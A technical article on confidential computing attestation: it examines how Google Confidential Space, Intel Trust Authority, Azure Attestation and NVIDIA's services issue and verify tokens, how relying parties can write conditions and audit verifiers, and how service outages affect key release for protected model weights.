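The operator still chooses the container, its arguments and its environment variables, but those choices become part of the evidence. *Confidential Space Security Review* (Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki, 2022) traces the measurements on AMD machines. Measurements of the firmware, boot loader, kernel and kernel command line go into the vTPM's PCRs, and the command line includes the dm-verity hash of the system disk. The launcher then adds the container's location, its digest (the hash that identifies its contents), its arguments, its environment variables and its restart policy.

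To get a token, software in the VM sends a TPM quote and the event logs to the verifier. After checking them, the verifier compares the kernel, boot settings and disk hashes with a database that Google maintains. The verifier copies the container's digest and settings into the token without evaluating them, and the relying party decides whether to accept them.

Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists no measurement of the firmware or the kernel. The token identifies the system image only by name and version number, in `swname` and `swversion`. A broker can compare `tdx_mrtd` in an Intel token with a firmware measurement that its owner has reviewed, but the Google token has no claim that allows this check.

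### Whose signature is behind the token

On AMD machines, Confidential Space uses SEV, an older technology than SEV-SNP. The vTPM signs the evidence with a key that Google certified when it created the VM. Gazdag and colleagues' list of what the VM sends to the verifier includes no report signed by AMD. Google Cloud counts the vTPM, the firmware, the verifier and the hypervisor (the host software that runs the VMs) as part of its own infrastructure. Google therefore vouches for every step from the first measurement to the finished token, including the statement that the processor is encrypting the VM's memory.

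Google cannot sign the evidence from Intel machines by itself. According to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, the processor's runtime registers record the Confidential Space measurements, and Google's verifier checks them. The `attester_tcb` claim is then `INTEL`, which indicates that the evidence is rooted in Intel's hardware.

A customer who wants the token to be backed by a chip maker's signature should require TDX in the `hwmodel` claim. Google's documentation gives the expected value as `GCP_INTEL_TDX` in one place and `INTEL_TDX` in another, so the customer should copy it from a real token.

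### Two companies and two keys

Suppose the company with the secret weights wants a private clinic to use its model on patients' scans, but the company must not see the scans and the clinic must not see the weights. The company writes a program that runs the model, the clinic reviews it, and they agree on the digest of the finished container. Google's tutorial *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* divides the work the same way between two invented companies, Primus, which owns the model, and Secundus, which runs it.

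The company encrypts the weights with a key in Google's key management service and keeps the key in its own project, an area of Google's cloud with its own permissions. The clinic encrypts the scans the same way, with a key in the clinic's project. Neither may use the other's key directly.

1. The clinic starts a VM from the Confidential Space image and gives the location of the agreed container.
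2. The launcher downloads and measures the container, obtains a token from Google's verifier, and saves it where the program can read it. The token is valid for an hour.
3. The program presents the token to workload identity federation, a Google service that exchanges outside credentials for temporary Google ones.
4. The service checks the token's signature and evaluates a condition that the company wrote. If the condition holds, the program receives temporary credentials for an account that may decrypt the weights.
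5. The program repeats the exchange under the clinic's condition to decrypt the scans.
6. The program runs the model and writes the results to the clinic's storage.

In Google's tutorial, Secundus later substitutes a container of its own. The exchange fails with an error because the credential does not meet the attribute condition, so that container never receives the model.

Separate projects protect the two companies from each other but not from Google, which issues the token, evaluates both conditions and stores both keys.

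### Writing the condition

The company could write the following condition, with the digest shortened here:

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE" &&
assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot" &&
"STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:837ccb60..." &&
"scan-runner@clinic-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
  in assertion.google_service_accounts
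```

Each line blocks a different misuse:

| Claim | Misuse it blocks |
|---|---|
| `swname` | The clinic runs the program on an ordinary VM, where its administrators can log in |
| `dbgstat` | The clinic runs the approved program on Google's debug image, which allows remote login |
| `support_attributes` | The clinic picks an old image that Google no longer supports |
| `image_digest` | The clinic runs the near-copy that writes the weights to disk |
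| `google_service_accounts` | A stranger obtains the approved container and uses the model without permission |

The debug image is easy to overlook because it has the same `swname` value as the production image, `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE`, and the container's digest is the same on both. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the debug image's status as `enable`, but the list of token claims has `enabled`. A condition that rejected only the spelling not used in the token would accept the debug image, so it is safer to require `disabled-since-boot`.

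Google supports each image for about six months. Starting on 1 April 2027, it will also remove the `STABLE` label when support ends. If the clinic is still running an image whose support has ended on that date, the company's condition will start to fail, even though neither the clinic nor the company has changed anything. Google can also remove the label early, for example after finding a critical flaw. The company benefits from this without having to follow Google's security notices, but it relies on Google to decide when to remove the label.

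The sample condition does not restrict the program's arguments or environment variables. If the program had a setting that wrote its working data to a log, the clinic could switch it on without changing the digest. The company can add tests on the claims `cmd_override` and `env_override`, which record what the operator changed. It can also limit those changes with a launch policy attached to the container, and the launcher will not start the container if the operator has violated the policy.

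If the program uses an H100, the condition should also require `cc_mode` to be `ON`. Another value, `DEVTOOLS`, means the GPU follows the same workflow with its protections disabled. Google Cloud notes that `cc_mode` attests only to the GPU's driver, not the whole device. The token also gives the driver and VBIOS versions, but unlike NVIDIA's token, it has no separate results for the GPU's signature, certificates and measurements. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per VM, so it can't run models that need several.

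Each new release of the program has a new digest, so both companies must update their conditions. Google also lets them specify a public key in the condition and accept any container signed with the matching private key. This saves work, but whoever holds the private key can approve a program that the other company has never seen. The clinic could guard against that by requiring a signature from its own reviewer.

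No condition can make up for a flaw in the approved program. The clinic controls the scans, and a malformed scan might exploit a bug in the code that reads them and expose the weights. The token would still be accurate, because the approved program would still be running.

### How old the platform's patches may be

For Intel machines, Google's token includes two claims about patches. `gcp_attester_tcb_status` uses Intel's status names, such as `UpToDate`, and `gcp_attester_tcb_date` gives the date of the platform's patch level. Google Cloud says the status shows that the platform was current when Google began rolling out the platform's firmware, but does not guarantee that Google's fleet still meets Intel's latest requirements.

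For example, Google might have begun rolling out version 1.5.16 of the TDX module before Intel raised its requirement in February 2026. Google's token could then have still listed the machine as up to date, while a verifier using Intel's early data rated the same machine out of date.

The date is therefore more useful than the status. A relying party can compare it with the dates of Intel's updates and set its own limit. But Google's list of claims for use in attestation policies includes neither the status nor the date, so the relying party may have to read the token itself to make this check. Google documents no equivalent claims for AMD machines.

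### Two ways to check a token

Google issues tokens in two forms. OIDC tokens follow OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for proving identity online, and PKI tokens carry their own certificates.

| | OIDC token | PKI token |
|---|---|---|
| What the relying party needs | Google's current public keys | Google's root certificate |
| How it gets them | Downloads them from Google as they change | Downloads the certificate once and stores it |
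| Works offline | No | Yes |
| Exposes the relying party's address to Google | Whenever it fetches keys | When it downloads the root certificate |

OIDC tokens are simpler to use because many services already accept them. Workload identity federation uses them by default. A relying party checks the signature with a published key, as it would for an Intel token.

A PKI token contains a chain of three certificates. The relying party confirms that the last one is identical to its stored root, checks the chain, and uses the first certificate to check the token's signature. Google's *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* shows a wearable-device maker checking a token this way before sending health data to a sleep-analysis program. Kolga and Lo (2025) say in *Innovate with Confidential Computing* that this method prevents the verifier's owner from collecting relying parties' IP addresses.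 These addresses could reveal which organisations are checking tokens, and when.

Verifying tokens offline makes it harder to respond to a stolen signing key. If Google stopped publishing a compromised key, relying parties that fetched the current keys would soon reject tokens signed with it. Google's sample code for PKI tokens checks the certificates' dates but not whether Google has revoked them, so a relying party that used only that code could keep accepting forged tokens until a certificate expired.

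Both forms prove that Google signed the token. Checking the signature offline keeps the relying party's address private, but it does not show whether Google's appraisal is correct.

### Relying parties outside Google

The company might prefer to keep its key outside Google's cloud. Since December 2023, a program in Confidential Space has been able to request tokens for outside relying parties. The relying party sends a nonce, and the program names the token's intended recipient, or audience, in its request. Google Cloud leaves this choice to the program so that a dishonest relying party cannot request a token meant for someone else's data.

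A nonce alone does not stop an attacker who relays messages between the two parties. Google therefore recommends deriving the nonce from the secret keys of their encrypted connection. The relying party calculates the same value from its end. If the attacker set up a separate connection with each side, the two values would differ and the relying party would reject the token.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has accepted attestation tokens from Google's verifier since March 2025. A company with a key in AWS registers the verifier there as an identity provider and writes a policy on a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. Google Cloud's sample policy requires a particular audience and container digest, the `swname` value `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE`, and a support label that includes `STABLE`. A program that meets these conditions can take on the role and use the company's key.

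The AWS part of the token includes the digest, the support labels, and the VM's project and zone, but not the debug status, the service account or the operator's changes to environment variables. The `STABLE` test is therefore also needed to exclude the debug image, which has no support label. If a developer removed that test, thinking it concerned only software updates, the clinic could run the approved program with remote login enabled. The company could use the project ID instead of the service account to limit who may run the program.

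As on Azure, moving the key elsewhere prevents the cloud provider from releasing it directly but doesn't protect it from a forged token.

### The NCC Group reviews

NCC Group's 2025 test, which included Intel's verifier, followed a review of Confidential Space in 2022:

| | 2022 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 15 August to 18 October, 68 person-days | 5 May to 2 June, 34 person-days |
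| Platform | AMD SEV with Google's verifier | Intel TDX with Google's and Intel's verifiers, and AWS |
| Scope | Verifier's web service, attestation agent, system image and overall design | Exchanges with both verifiers, system configuration, launcher and threat model |
| Exclusions | Side channels, physical access to the processor, collusion by the program's author | Intel TDX itself |
| Findings | No vulnerabilities | 7 low-severity and 5 informational |

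The exclusions cover some serious threats. For example, a review that excludes TDX cannot show whether Confidential Space would withstand an attack like TEE.fail. The 2022 team tested Google's verifier without its source code, and the 2025 team reviewed only the launcher's code. Google says it has audited the verifier, but neither NCC review gives customers an outside opinion on the verifier's code, which decides which machines pass.

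The 2025 findings mostly concern how much damage an attacker could do after breaking into the VM. Pey and colleagues found that most processes ran with full administrator rights and that AppArmor, a Linux feature for restricting programs, was on but had no rules to enforce. The hardened image also contained tools such as Python and SSH, which an intruder could use to send data out. The team marked two other findings as false positives after Google explained them.

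For one informational finding, the testers built containers that sent their tokens out of the VM, then used one token on an outside computer to obtain Google credentials that were valid for another 51 minutes. Workload identity federation gives credentials to whoever presents the token, whereas the broker in the NIST prototype encrypts its reply for the VM. A program that leaks its token therefore also gives away access to the data. The testers suggested accepting a token only from the IP address of the VM it describes.

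Pey and colleagues also warned about AWS policies that omit the support label and found no safeguard against that mistake. Google's current sample policy includes the label.

The report records all 12 confirmed findings as "Reported" and lists no fixes. Google's release notes up to August 2026 don't mention fixes for them either, although many entries announce a new image without describing what changed.

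### What choosing Intel's verifier changes

Customers can replace Google's verifier, which is the default, with Intel Trust Authority if the VM runs on TDX. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that this option was generally available. To use it, the clinic puts an Intel API key in the VM's settings, the program requests its token from a different local address, and the company changes its condition to trust Intel as the issuer.

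The company should keep the test on `swname` because it protects the company whether or not Intel issues a token when the firmware or system image doesn't match Google's reference values. During the preview, Intel still issued a token in such cases and marked the failure only by setting `swname` to `GCE`. Intel planned to withhold these tokens after the preview.

If the company accepts only Intel's tokens, a forged Google token no longer gives access to its key. Yu, Yeluri and colleagues write in *Intel Tiber Trust Authority Integrates with Google Cloud Confidential Space* that a program can also fetch a token from each service. A broker run by the company could require both tokens, with the same nonce in each. A forger would then need both signing keys, but a bad reference value from Google could still cause both verifiers to give a wrong result.

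Changing the verifier has much less effect if the key stays in Google's key service, because Google would still evaluate the release condition and could release the key without any token. Pey and colleagues tested a design that used both Intel's verifier and storage on AWS, and concluded that customers no longer had to trust Google implicitly. That conclusion may not apply to a company that adopts only Intel's verifier.

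Even with both changes, Google supplies the firmware, the system image and the launcher that run alongside the company's program. The reviewers were particularly concerned about the launcher and a second Google program that receives settings over the network. Both ran with full administrator rights, and the second lacked common defences against memory errors. Pey and colleagues noted that such programs might be open to attack from Google's control network, and that an insider who broke into one could read the container's memory, including the weights. Intel's token would still be correct, because the measurements record which software started, not what happened to it afterwards.

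## How to check a hosted verifier

A valid signature on a token shows which company issued the token, but not whether that company's software appraised the evidence properly. If someone inside a verifier's data centre replaced the appraisal program with one that approved every machine, its tokens could still carry valid signatures.

*Verifier Governance* (2025), from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority. It says the operator should be able to prove that the service runs the expected code in a secure configuration and applies each customer's current policies. Microsoft and Intel try to prove what code their verifiers run by putting them inside TEEs and letting customers attest them. The customer then needs a separate set of endorsements and reference values to appraise the verifier.

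### Azure Attestation's four checks

Azure Attestation validates quotes, evaluates policies and signs tokens inside an SGX enclave. Microsoft says there is "no way that a Microsoft operator could tamper" with the service. The evidence for this is an SGX quote in the certificate for the token-signing key. That certificate is self-signed, so trust in the key depends on the quote instead of a certificate authority.

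Microsoft describes four checks that the company's key broker can make:

1. **Token signature.** The broker downloads the signing certificates from Microsoft's published address, picks the one whose key ID matches the token's, and checks the signature.
2. **Quote.** The broker takes the SGX quote out of the certificate and verifies it against Intel's certificates. A valid quote shows that some enclave was running on a genuine Intel processor.
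3. **Match between quote and key.** The broker hashes the signing key's public half and compares the result with the data field in the quote. Without this check, a forger could copy Microsoft's genuine quote into a certificate for the forger's own key.
4. **Signer.** The broker compares the quote's `MRSIGNER` value with the one Microsoft expects. Without this check, a forger could write an enclave, run it on a genuine processor and pass the other three.

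A broker can use Azure's tokens after checking only the signature, and Microsoft presents the other checks as optional. Those checks add little work because they concern the certificate, so the broker can run them once for each new certificate and save the result.

The expected signer value is harder to get because a customer has to ask for it through Azure's support page. Microsoft then warns the customer two months before the service starts using a new value. The service stops using the old value a month after the switch, so the broker has to accept both during that month.

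These instructions cover only SGX. Microsoft also runs the service in confidential VMs on AMD processors, and the function in its client library that verifies the signing certificate works only in regions where the service uses SGX.

### Who signed the code and which code runs

An SGX quote identifies an enclave in two ways. Intel defines `MRENCLAVE` as a hash of the enclave's code, initial data and memory layout, so any change to the program changes the value. `MRSIGNER` is a hash of the program signer's public key, so it is the same for every program signed with that key.

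Microsoft's instructions give `MRSIGNER` as an example of a code measurement, but it does not measure code. The difference matters in these cases:

| What runs in the enclave | Check of `MRSIGNER` | Check of `MRENCLAVE` |
|---|---|---|
| A program signed by someone else | Fails | Fails |
| An old version of Azure Attestation with a known flaw | Passes if the signing key is the same | Fails once the customer removes the old hash |
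| A version that approves every machine, signed with Microsoft's key | Passes | Fails |
| The version the customer expects | Passes | Passes |

The signer check therefore protects the company from an intruder or administrator who can replace software on Azure's servers but cannot get the replacement signed. It does not protect against someone who can use Microsoft's code-signing key, or against Microsoft itself.

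Checking other fields in the quote gives some further protection. An enclave's developer assigns it a product number and a security version, and raises the version after security-related changes. A broker that knew the right values could reject old versions. It should also reject any enclave in debug mode, because that mode would expose the token-signing key. But someone with Microsoft's code-signing key could put acceptable numbers on a malicious version.

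The signer value has a practical advantage because it stays the same across updates. An exact hash changes with every release, so each customer's broker would need the new one before it could accept tokens again. Microsoft uses exact hashes where it controls both sides. According to Microsoft's *Establish trust on Azure confidential ledger*, a server can join that ledger's network only if its `MRENCLAVE` value is on an auditable list.

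A verifier running the right code can still apply the wrong policy, so Azure Attestation also returns a hash of the policy that reached its enclave, which the customer can compare with a hash of the policy it sent. In "isolated" mode, the customer must also sign every policy change with a key whose certificate it has registered, so someone who hijacked one of the customer's Azure accounts could not loosen the policy without that key.

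### Microsoft's ledger of builds

Microsoft's public ledger of signed releases addresses part of the signer problem. According to Microsoft, an entry records who signed a build, information about the build, and the measurements of the service in production. A customer can take the enclave's measurements from the quote in Azure Attestation's signing certificate and look for a matching entry. If no entry matches, the broker can refuse the token.

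The ledger is a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains. For each entry, the ledger issues a receipt containing the hashes needed to get from that entry to the root, and a signature on the root. To check a receipt, the customer hashes the entry, combines the result with each hash in turn, and checks the signature against the resulting root. For a ledger with a million entries, this takes only about 20 such steps, and the customer can do them offline.

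Someone with a stolen signing key could still add a malicious build to the ledger and get a valid receipt for it. But the entry would be public and permanent, so anyone watching the ledger could notice it. Microsoft calls this "detection over prevention".

Microsoft also runs the ledger, inside confidential computing hardware. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who broke the hardware's protection could create conflicting versions of the ledger, and that a malicious operator could restart it from an earlier point and drop the later entries. Customers can detect either attack by keeping old receipts and checking that they are still consistent with the current ledger. The security firm IOActive audited the system between April and June 2025. Its report, *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025), lists one medium-risk issue, fixed during the audit, and notes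 that some assurances depend on hardware, system secrets and users.

Even a perfect ledger would show only that Microsoft had disclosed a build with a certain hash. Someone has to read the build's source code to learn what it does. Microsoft's pages about the ledger link to the source code of the ledger software, but not to Azure Attestation's.

### Intel's Faithful Verification

Intel lets customers audit individual tokens. According to Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024), every Trust Authority service involved in producing a token runs in an SGX enclave. When a service starts, Intel stores its quote in a ledger-backed database, along with the collateral and the requirements in force at the time. Each token's `verifier_instance_ids` claim lists the service instances that handled it.

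The customer gives a token to a command-line program, which requests an audit report on the token from Intel. The program verifies each instance's quote using Intel's SGX libraries and fresh data from Intel's certificate service, without using Trust Authority. It also checks each instance against a list of permitted services. Intel keeps the records for two years.

In Intel's sample, the token names three instances:

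| Service | Instance | Started (2 February 2023) | Quote | Permitted list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `appraisal-service` | 052335ca… | 16:19 | Valid | Passed | Faithful |
| `quote-verification-service` | cb8452ac… | 16:18 | Valid | Passed | Faithful |
| `tee-caching-service` | ceb6e9a3… | 16:18 | Valid | Passed | Faithful |

The permitted list gives each service's `MRENCLAVE`, `MRSIGNER` and version number. It therefore identifies the exact code, which Azure's signer check does not.

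The sample report dates from 7 February, five days after the services started. Its quotes show what Intel loaded into each enclave at the start, but they would not reveal whether an attacker had since exploited a bug in the running program. Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023) says that a controller periodically challenges the services and records the results.

Intel also shows a failed audit. All three services match the permitted list, but none of their quotes verifies, so the program reports them as not faithful. This is the right result because anyone can write an approved hash into a quote that lacks a valid signature.

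In the same run, the quote for the audit report has the status `SW_HARDENING_NEEDED`, and the program continues. Intel says it has added the software defences this status requires, but acknowledges that a quote cannot show this, so the customer has to trust Intel on this.

### What the audit leaves to Intel

Intel supplies everything the audit relies on: the processors, the certificates and patch ratings, the services' code, the permitted list, the stored records and the program that checks them. Intel describes the finding as a match with "Intel's expected policy". An outsider can confirm that an enclave had the hash Intel expected, but cannot tell whether a program with that hash appraises evidence properly without seeing the source code.

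The audit can still catch an intruder or a rogue administrator who runs altered software on Trust Authority's servers but cannot change the permitted list. To cheat its customers undetected, Intel would have to put the altered program's hash on the list or falsify the records. Customers who saved their reports and compared them might notice a list that Intel had made for only one of them.

The quote in Azure's certificate contains a hash of the key that signs Azure's tokens, but Intel doesn't describe any link between its services' quotes and its own signing key. Intel's Trust Authority releases protected assets only to services that meet its requirements, so the signing key should stay inside approved enclaves. But if a thief got the key out, they might copy the instance IDs from a genuine token into a forged one. The program would then be checking genuine services that had never handled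 the forged token, and none of the documented checks would reveal this.

The download has a similar weakness. The archive contains the program, its signature and a certificate. Intel's instructions cover checking the signature with the key in that certificate, but not checking who issued the certificate. Someone who replaced the archive could include their own certificate and signature, and the check would succeed.

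The audit also covers only Intel's service, so a "faithful" result doesn't show how NVIDIA reached the GPU verdict that Intel copies into the token.

Microsoft's and Intel's methods both depend on SGX quotes being hard to forge. Someone who obtained a genuine Intel key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could try to forge a quote for the verifier's own enclave. The forger would still have to get that quote into Microsoft's certificate or Intel's records, or intercept the customer's request for it.

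### What NVIDIA and Google let outsiders check

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes using the company's hosted verifier, NRAS, as the "most secure" option. NVIDIA's introduction to the service says that NRAS runs in an attested enclave, but it doesn't name the type of enclave, publish a measurement or explain how to get a quote. The release notes from 2023 to August 2025 include none of these details either.

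NVIDIA publishes the public key for checking its tokens, so a customer can confirm that a token came from NVIDIA. However, the customer has no documented way to confirm that the key belongs to an enclave or to find out what code the enclave runs. NVIDIA may well attest the enclave internally, but that gives the customer no evidence.

Google does not appear to offer an equivalent of Azure's quote or Intel's audit. Both of Google Cloud's token formats establish only that Google signed the token. NCC Group has reviewed Confidential Space, but its reviews describe the system as it was when reviewed and cannot show which code produced a token today.

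Customers may also be able to get a second check of Google's machines. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that DigiCert, a certificate company, developed a service with Google that checks workloads and infrastructure independently and complements the cloud operator's own attestation. If the two checks disagreed, the customer would have a reason to withhold its key. Agreement would make an error less likely, but would not show what code Google's verifier runs.

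### What would close the gap

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) starts from the fact that attestation can identify a program but cannot reveal a backdoor in it. It proposes three levels of openness, each of which adds a group of reviewers:

| Level | Who reviews the code | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that wrote it | A signed endorsement of the program's exact hash, in a public log |
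| 2 | Outside experts with private access | Reproducible builds and signed reviews |
| 3 | Anyone | Published source code |

If a hosted verifier were at the first level, the broker could check that the verifier's hash had a current endorsement, which would expose a version made for one customer. Microsoft's ledger comes close to this, but the framework calls for a log run by a party independent of the code's owner.

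Reproducible builds always produce an identical file from the same source code and settings, so a reviewer can build the program and confirm that its hash matches the one in the log. This links the review to the program that is running. Ordinary audits may lack this link. For example, the framework notes that a published audit of AWS's Nitro system offers no technical guarantee that the audited designs match what AWS runs.

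Reproducible builds can be hard to achieve. The framework's alternative is a trusted builder, a service that compiles the program and signs a record of how it did so. Reviewers then have to trust that service. Google's Oak project, for example, runs one on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so that Google does not control the infrastructure.

Intel already publishes the source code of its TDX module with reproducible builds. If it did the same for Trust Authority, outsiders could match the hashes on the permitted list to source code. Customers would still depend on Intel's processors and certificates, because there is no comparable way to check that a chip matches its published design.

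A public log helps only if someone checks it, because logging a statement lets people find it but doesn't make it true. A dishonest log operator could also show different entries to different people. The framework therefore relies on monitors, which are independent programs that check the entries and compare the entries each has received.

A verifier's verdicts depend on its code and on policies and reference values that it may load later, so the exact hash of the code does not determine them. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore requires tamper-evident records of policies (which it defines to include endorsements and reference values), keys and decisions. These records must include who approved each change and which policy produced each decision.

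The consortium also recommends keeping some of these policies confidential because they could help an attacker, although it regards secrecy as only an extra layer of defence. An operator could keep its policies confidential but still allow them to be checked by publishing their hashes and showing the contents only to customers and auditors.

### Before the key is released, or afterwards

The company needs to make as many of these checks as it can before the broker releases the key. If it finds out afterward that the verifier was compromised, someone may already have copied its model weights, and it cannot take back the copy.

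Azure's checks work well here because the broker can finish them before it accepts a new signing certificate. The broker could also require a ledger entry for the enclave's measurements and refuse a new build until someone at the company has looked at it.

Intel's audit is harder to fit in. The relying party guide lists it as an optional step before the decision, but when Intel wrote the guide, the audit was available only as a command-line program, with no API. The broker would also have to finish before the token expired, and tokens in Intel's newer sample last five minutes. It could save time by keeping a list of instances that had already passed and running the program only when a token named a new one. The services in the sample had been running for five days, so new instances might not appear often.

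An audit afterwards is still useful. The company could check each day's tokens overnight and stop releasing keys if any failed. It should save the full reports, because Intel cannot produce them for tokens more than two years old.

The framework allows outside reviews to come after a release, since an urgent security fix may be needed sooner. The endorsement can include a date by which an outside reviewer will certify the program. Until that date, the company has to choose between an unreviewed fix, an older version with a known flaw, and releasing no keys.

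A relying party can also check the verdict by having a second service, or its own verifier, appraise the same evidence. The draft token format from Kostal and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA would make this easier because it has an optional field for the complete original evidence. A broker could have that evidence appraised again before releasing the key, or store it for a later audit. A second verifier could catch a false approval even if the first one's enclave, certificates and code all appeared to be in order, but it would repeat the error if both used the same bad reference value.

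## Outages, delays and caching

A second verifier can also serve as a backup when the first does not respond, but only if the two do not depend on the same services. Attesting a processor and a GPU together requires responses from several online services, some of which the customer never contacts directly. A machine that is just starting usually does not receive the key if even one response is missing.

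### The calls behind one key release

For the company's TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs, verified by Intel Trust Authority, the calls are these:

| Caller | Service called | What fails without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| VM | Intel Trust Authority, for a nonce | The VM cannot begin to collect evidence |
| Quote service on the host | Local certificate cache, or Intel's provisioning service | The host cannot produce a quote, unless it already has its certificate |
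| VM | Intel Trust Authority, with the evidence | The VM gets no token |
| Intel Trust Authority | Source of Intel's patch-level and revocation data | Nothing at first, if Intel has a stored copy that is still valid |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA's hosted verifier, NRAS | The VM gets no token, even for the processor |
| NRAS | NVIDIA's manifest service (RIM) | The GPU appraisal, unless NRAS has a copy of the manifests |
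| NRAS | NVIDIA's revocation service (OCSP) | The GPU appraisal, unless NRAS accepts a stored answer |
| Key broker | Intel's published signing certificates | The broker cannot check the token, unless it saved the certificates |
| VM, then key broker | Key broker, then key store | The VM has a good token but no key |

On an AMD machine, the verifier needs a certificate from AMD's Key Distribution System (KDS) instead of Intel's data. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting a confidential deployment, also includes the registry that stores the container image. If the registry is down, a VM can pass attestation but have no program to run.

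An outage stops new VMs, restarted VMs, and any VM that has to attest again to keep working, but a VM that already has its key keeps it. A company that adds machines whenever demand rises would notice a two-hour outage at its busiest time, though a company that rarely restarts its machines might not notice it.

### When NVIDIA's service does not answer

If NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS) is slow or down, Intel's verifier returns an error instead of a token, even when it has everything it needs to check the processor.

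The nonce may expire during a long delay. The VM can't put a new nonce into the old evidence, because the signatures from the processor and the GPUs cover the old one. It has to request another nonce and collect fresh evidence from the processor and every GPU. Intel advises customers to build retries into their client software. Those retries should start by requesting a new nonce, because resending a request with an expired one will fail.

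During an outage at NVIDIA, the VM could still request a token from Intel that covers only the processor. The company's policy would reject this token because it requires a true overall result for the GPUs. A policy that tested the GPU claims only when they were present would accept it, and the broker would release the key to a VM whose GPUs nobody had checked. Malicious software can omit the GPU claims at any time, so the broker needs this requirement even when every service is working.

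The VM can download the weights while it waits for the key, because they are encrypted.

Intel also offers an optional local GPU verifier, which saves a call to NRAS by having Trust Authority compare the GPU's measurements itself. Trust Authority still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA, so an outage of the service that supplies either one can cause a failure. In June 2026, Intel was still working to make the local verifier's error handling match NRAS's. Client software that recognises particular NRAS errors may therefore need changes before a customer switches.

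### An availability sum

A chain of services is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose that Intel Trust Authority is available 99.95% of the time, and that NRAS, the manifest service and the revocation service are each available 99.9% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. If the four fail independently and every request needs all of them, the availability of the whole chain is:

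0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9965

The chain works 99.65% of the time and is down for about 31 hours a year. A company that started ten VMs a day would hit an outage on about 13 of its 3,650 starts each year.

The same invented figures show what the company could gain by removing calls:

| Arrangement | Availability | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four services needed | 99.65% | 31 |
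| Local GPU verifier instead of NRAS | 99.75% | 22 |
| Local GPU verifier and stored manifests | 99.85% | 13 |
| Local GPU verifier, stored manifests and stored revocation answers | 99.95% | 4 |

The last row is optimistic, because a stored revocation answer covers an outage only until the answer expires. The table also leaves out failures of the local verifier.

Real services do not fail independently. NVIDIA's three services share an operator and require keys from the same account system, so one fault could stop all of them. If their outages always overlapped, the downtime in the first row would be 13 hours a year instead of 31.

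A backup verifier helps less, however, if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. Two independent verifiers, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. If both also needed the same revocation service, with the same 99.9% availability, the company would be unable to use either for almost nine hours a year. The shared service may not be obvious. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* records a reply from NVIDIA's manifest service in April 2025 that has headers from Amazon's web gateway. A customer whose backup verifier also runs on Amazon's cloud might lose the backup and NVIDIA's service at once.

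Retries help with short faults. If interruptions shorter than two minutes made up half of the 31 hours of downtime, a client that kept retrying for two minutes would get past them and lose only the other half, about 15 hours. Retries don't help with a long outage, and thousands of clients retrying at once can slow a service's recovery, so clients should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay to avoid all returning together.

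### Recorded outages

Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes how every confidential VM on one of the company's TDX hosts lost attestation for 201 minutes. New VMs also could not launch on that host.

The fault affected the call in the second row of the table. Intel's quote generation service, which has to run on the same physical machine as the VM, had a network-related failure at 23:43 UTC. It sent malformed requests to the certificate cache and got "not found" errors. Phala had no alert for this and learned of it from a customer 71 minutes later. Its engineers then took almost two hours to trace the fault to the quote service, and restarting that service fixed it. Another hosted verifier would not have helped, because the host could not produce a quote to verify.

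NVIDIA's cloud platform, NGC, had problems for 2 hours and 40 minutes on 10 June 2025, but the company did not list attestation among the affected services. *Issues with NGC services* (2025) names only Cloud Functions, which runs customers' code. NVIDIA's status page has separate entries for the attestation services NRAS, RIM and OCSP, so the company could have marked them as affected.

NVIDIA's *Issues with Core & Catalog service* (2026) reports a fault on 27 April 2026 that affected NGC's core services and software catalogue for about 70 minutes. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a third-party copy of NVIDIA's notices, lists 14 incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, totalling almost 71 hours. None of them lists attestation among the affected services. The longest incident lasted nearly 23 hours and raised the error rate of Cloud Functions.

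By early November 2026, Pingoru's *Is NVIDIA NGC down?* counted 15 incidents in the previous 12 months and again listed no attestation service among those affected. But the tracker may not cover attestation at all, since it follows eight components and NVIDIA's page listed ten in June 2025. Status pages also show only what an operator decides to post, and they can miss brief timeouts that are long enough to use up a nonce.

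A customer can get better evidence by timing its own requests, with separate measurements for the quote, Intel's reply and the broker's reply. Intel's reply time includes the wait for NVIDIA, so comparing it with the time for a processor-only request roughly shows how much delay the GPU check adds.

According to Microsoft's documentation, when a region running Azure Attestation fails, a second region takes over automatically and customers keep using the same address. Attestation requests and policy changes continue to work, but customers cannot create new attestation providers in the first region. Connections open at the time of the failure end in errors or timeouts. Retrying should work, but a client that treats the first error as a failed attestation could shut down a healthy VM.

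Choosing another verifier would not remove this dependence, because Azure's AMD machines would still go through the automatic check at boot. An outage in both regions could stop them from starting.

### API keys, rate limits and terms

A service can reject a customer's requests even when it is running normally. NVIDIA announced that NRAS, RIM and OCSP would require API keys from 15 August 2025. It said in the same notice that requests without a key would face rate limits that significantly reduce performance, which suggests that it would still answer some of them.

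According to Intel's instructions from June 2026, a customer can include an NVIDIA key in its request to Trust Authority, and Intel passes the key on to NRAS. Without a key, NVIDIA guarantees no level of availability and may throttle the requests. Intel strongly recommends a key for production use. In the passport model, the customer's VM therefore needs two keys, one for Intel and one for NVIDIA, and a problem with either could leave it without a token.

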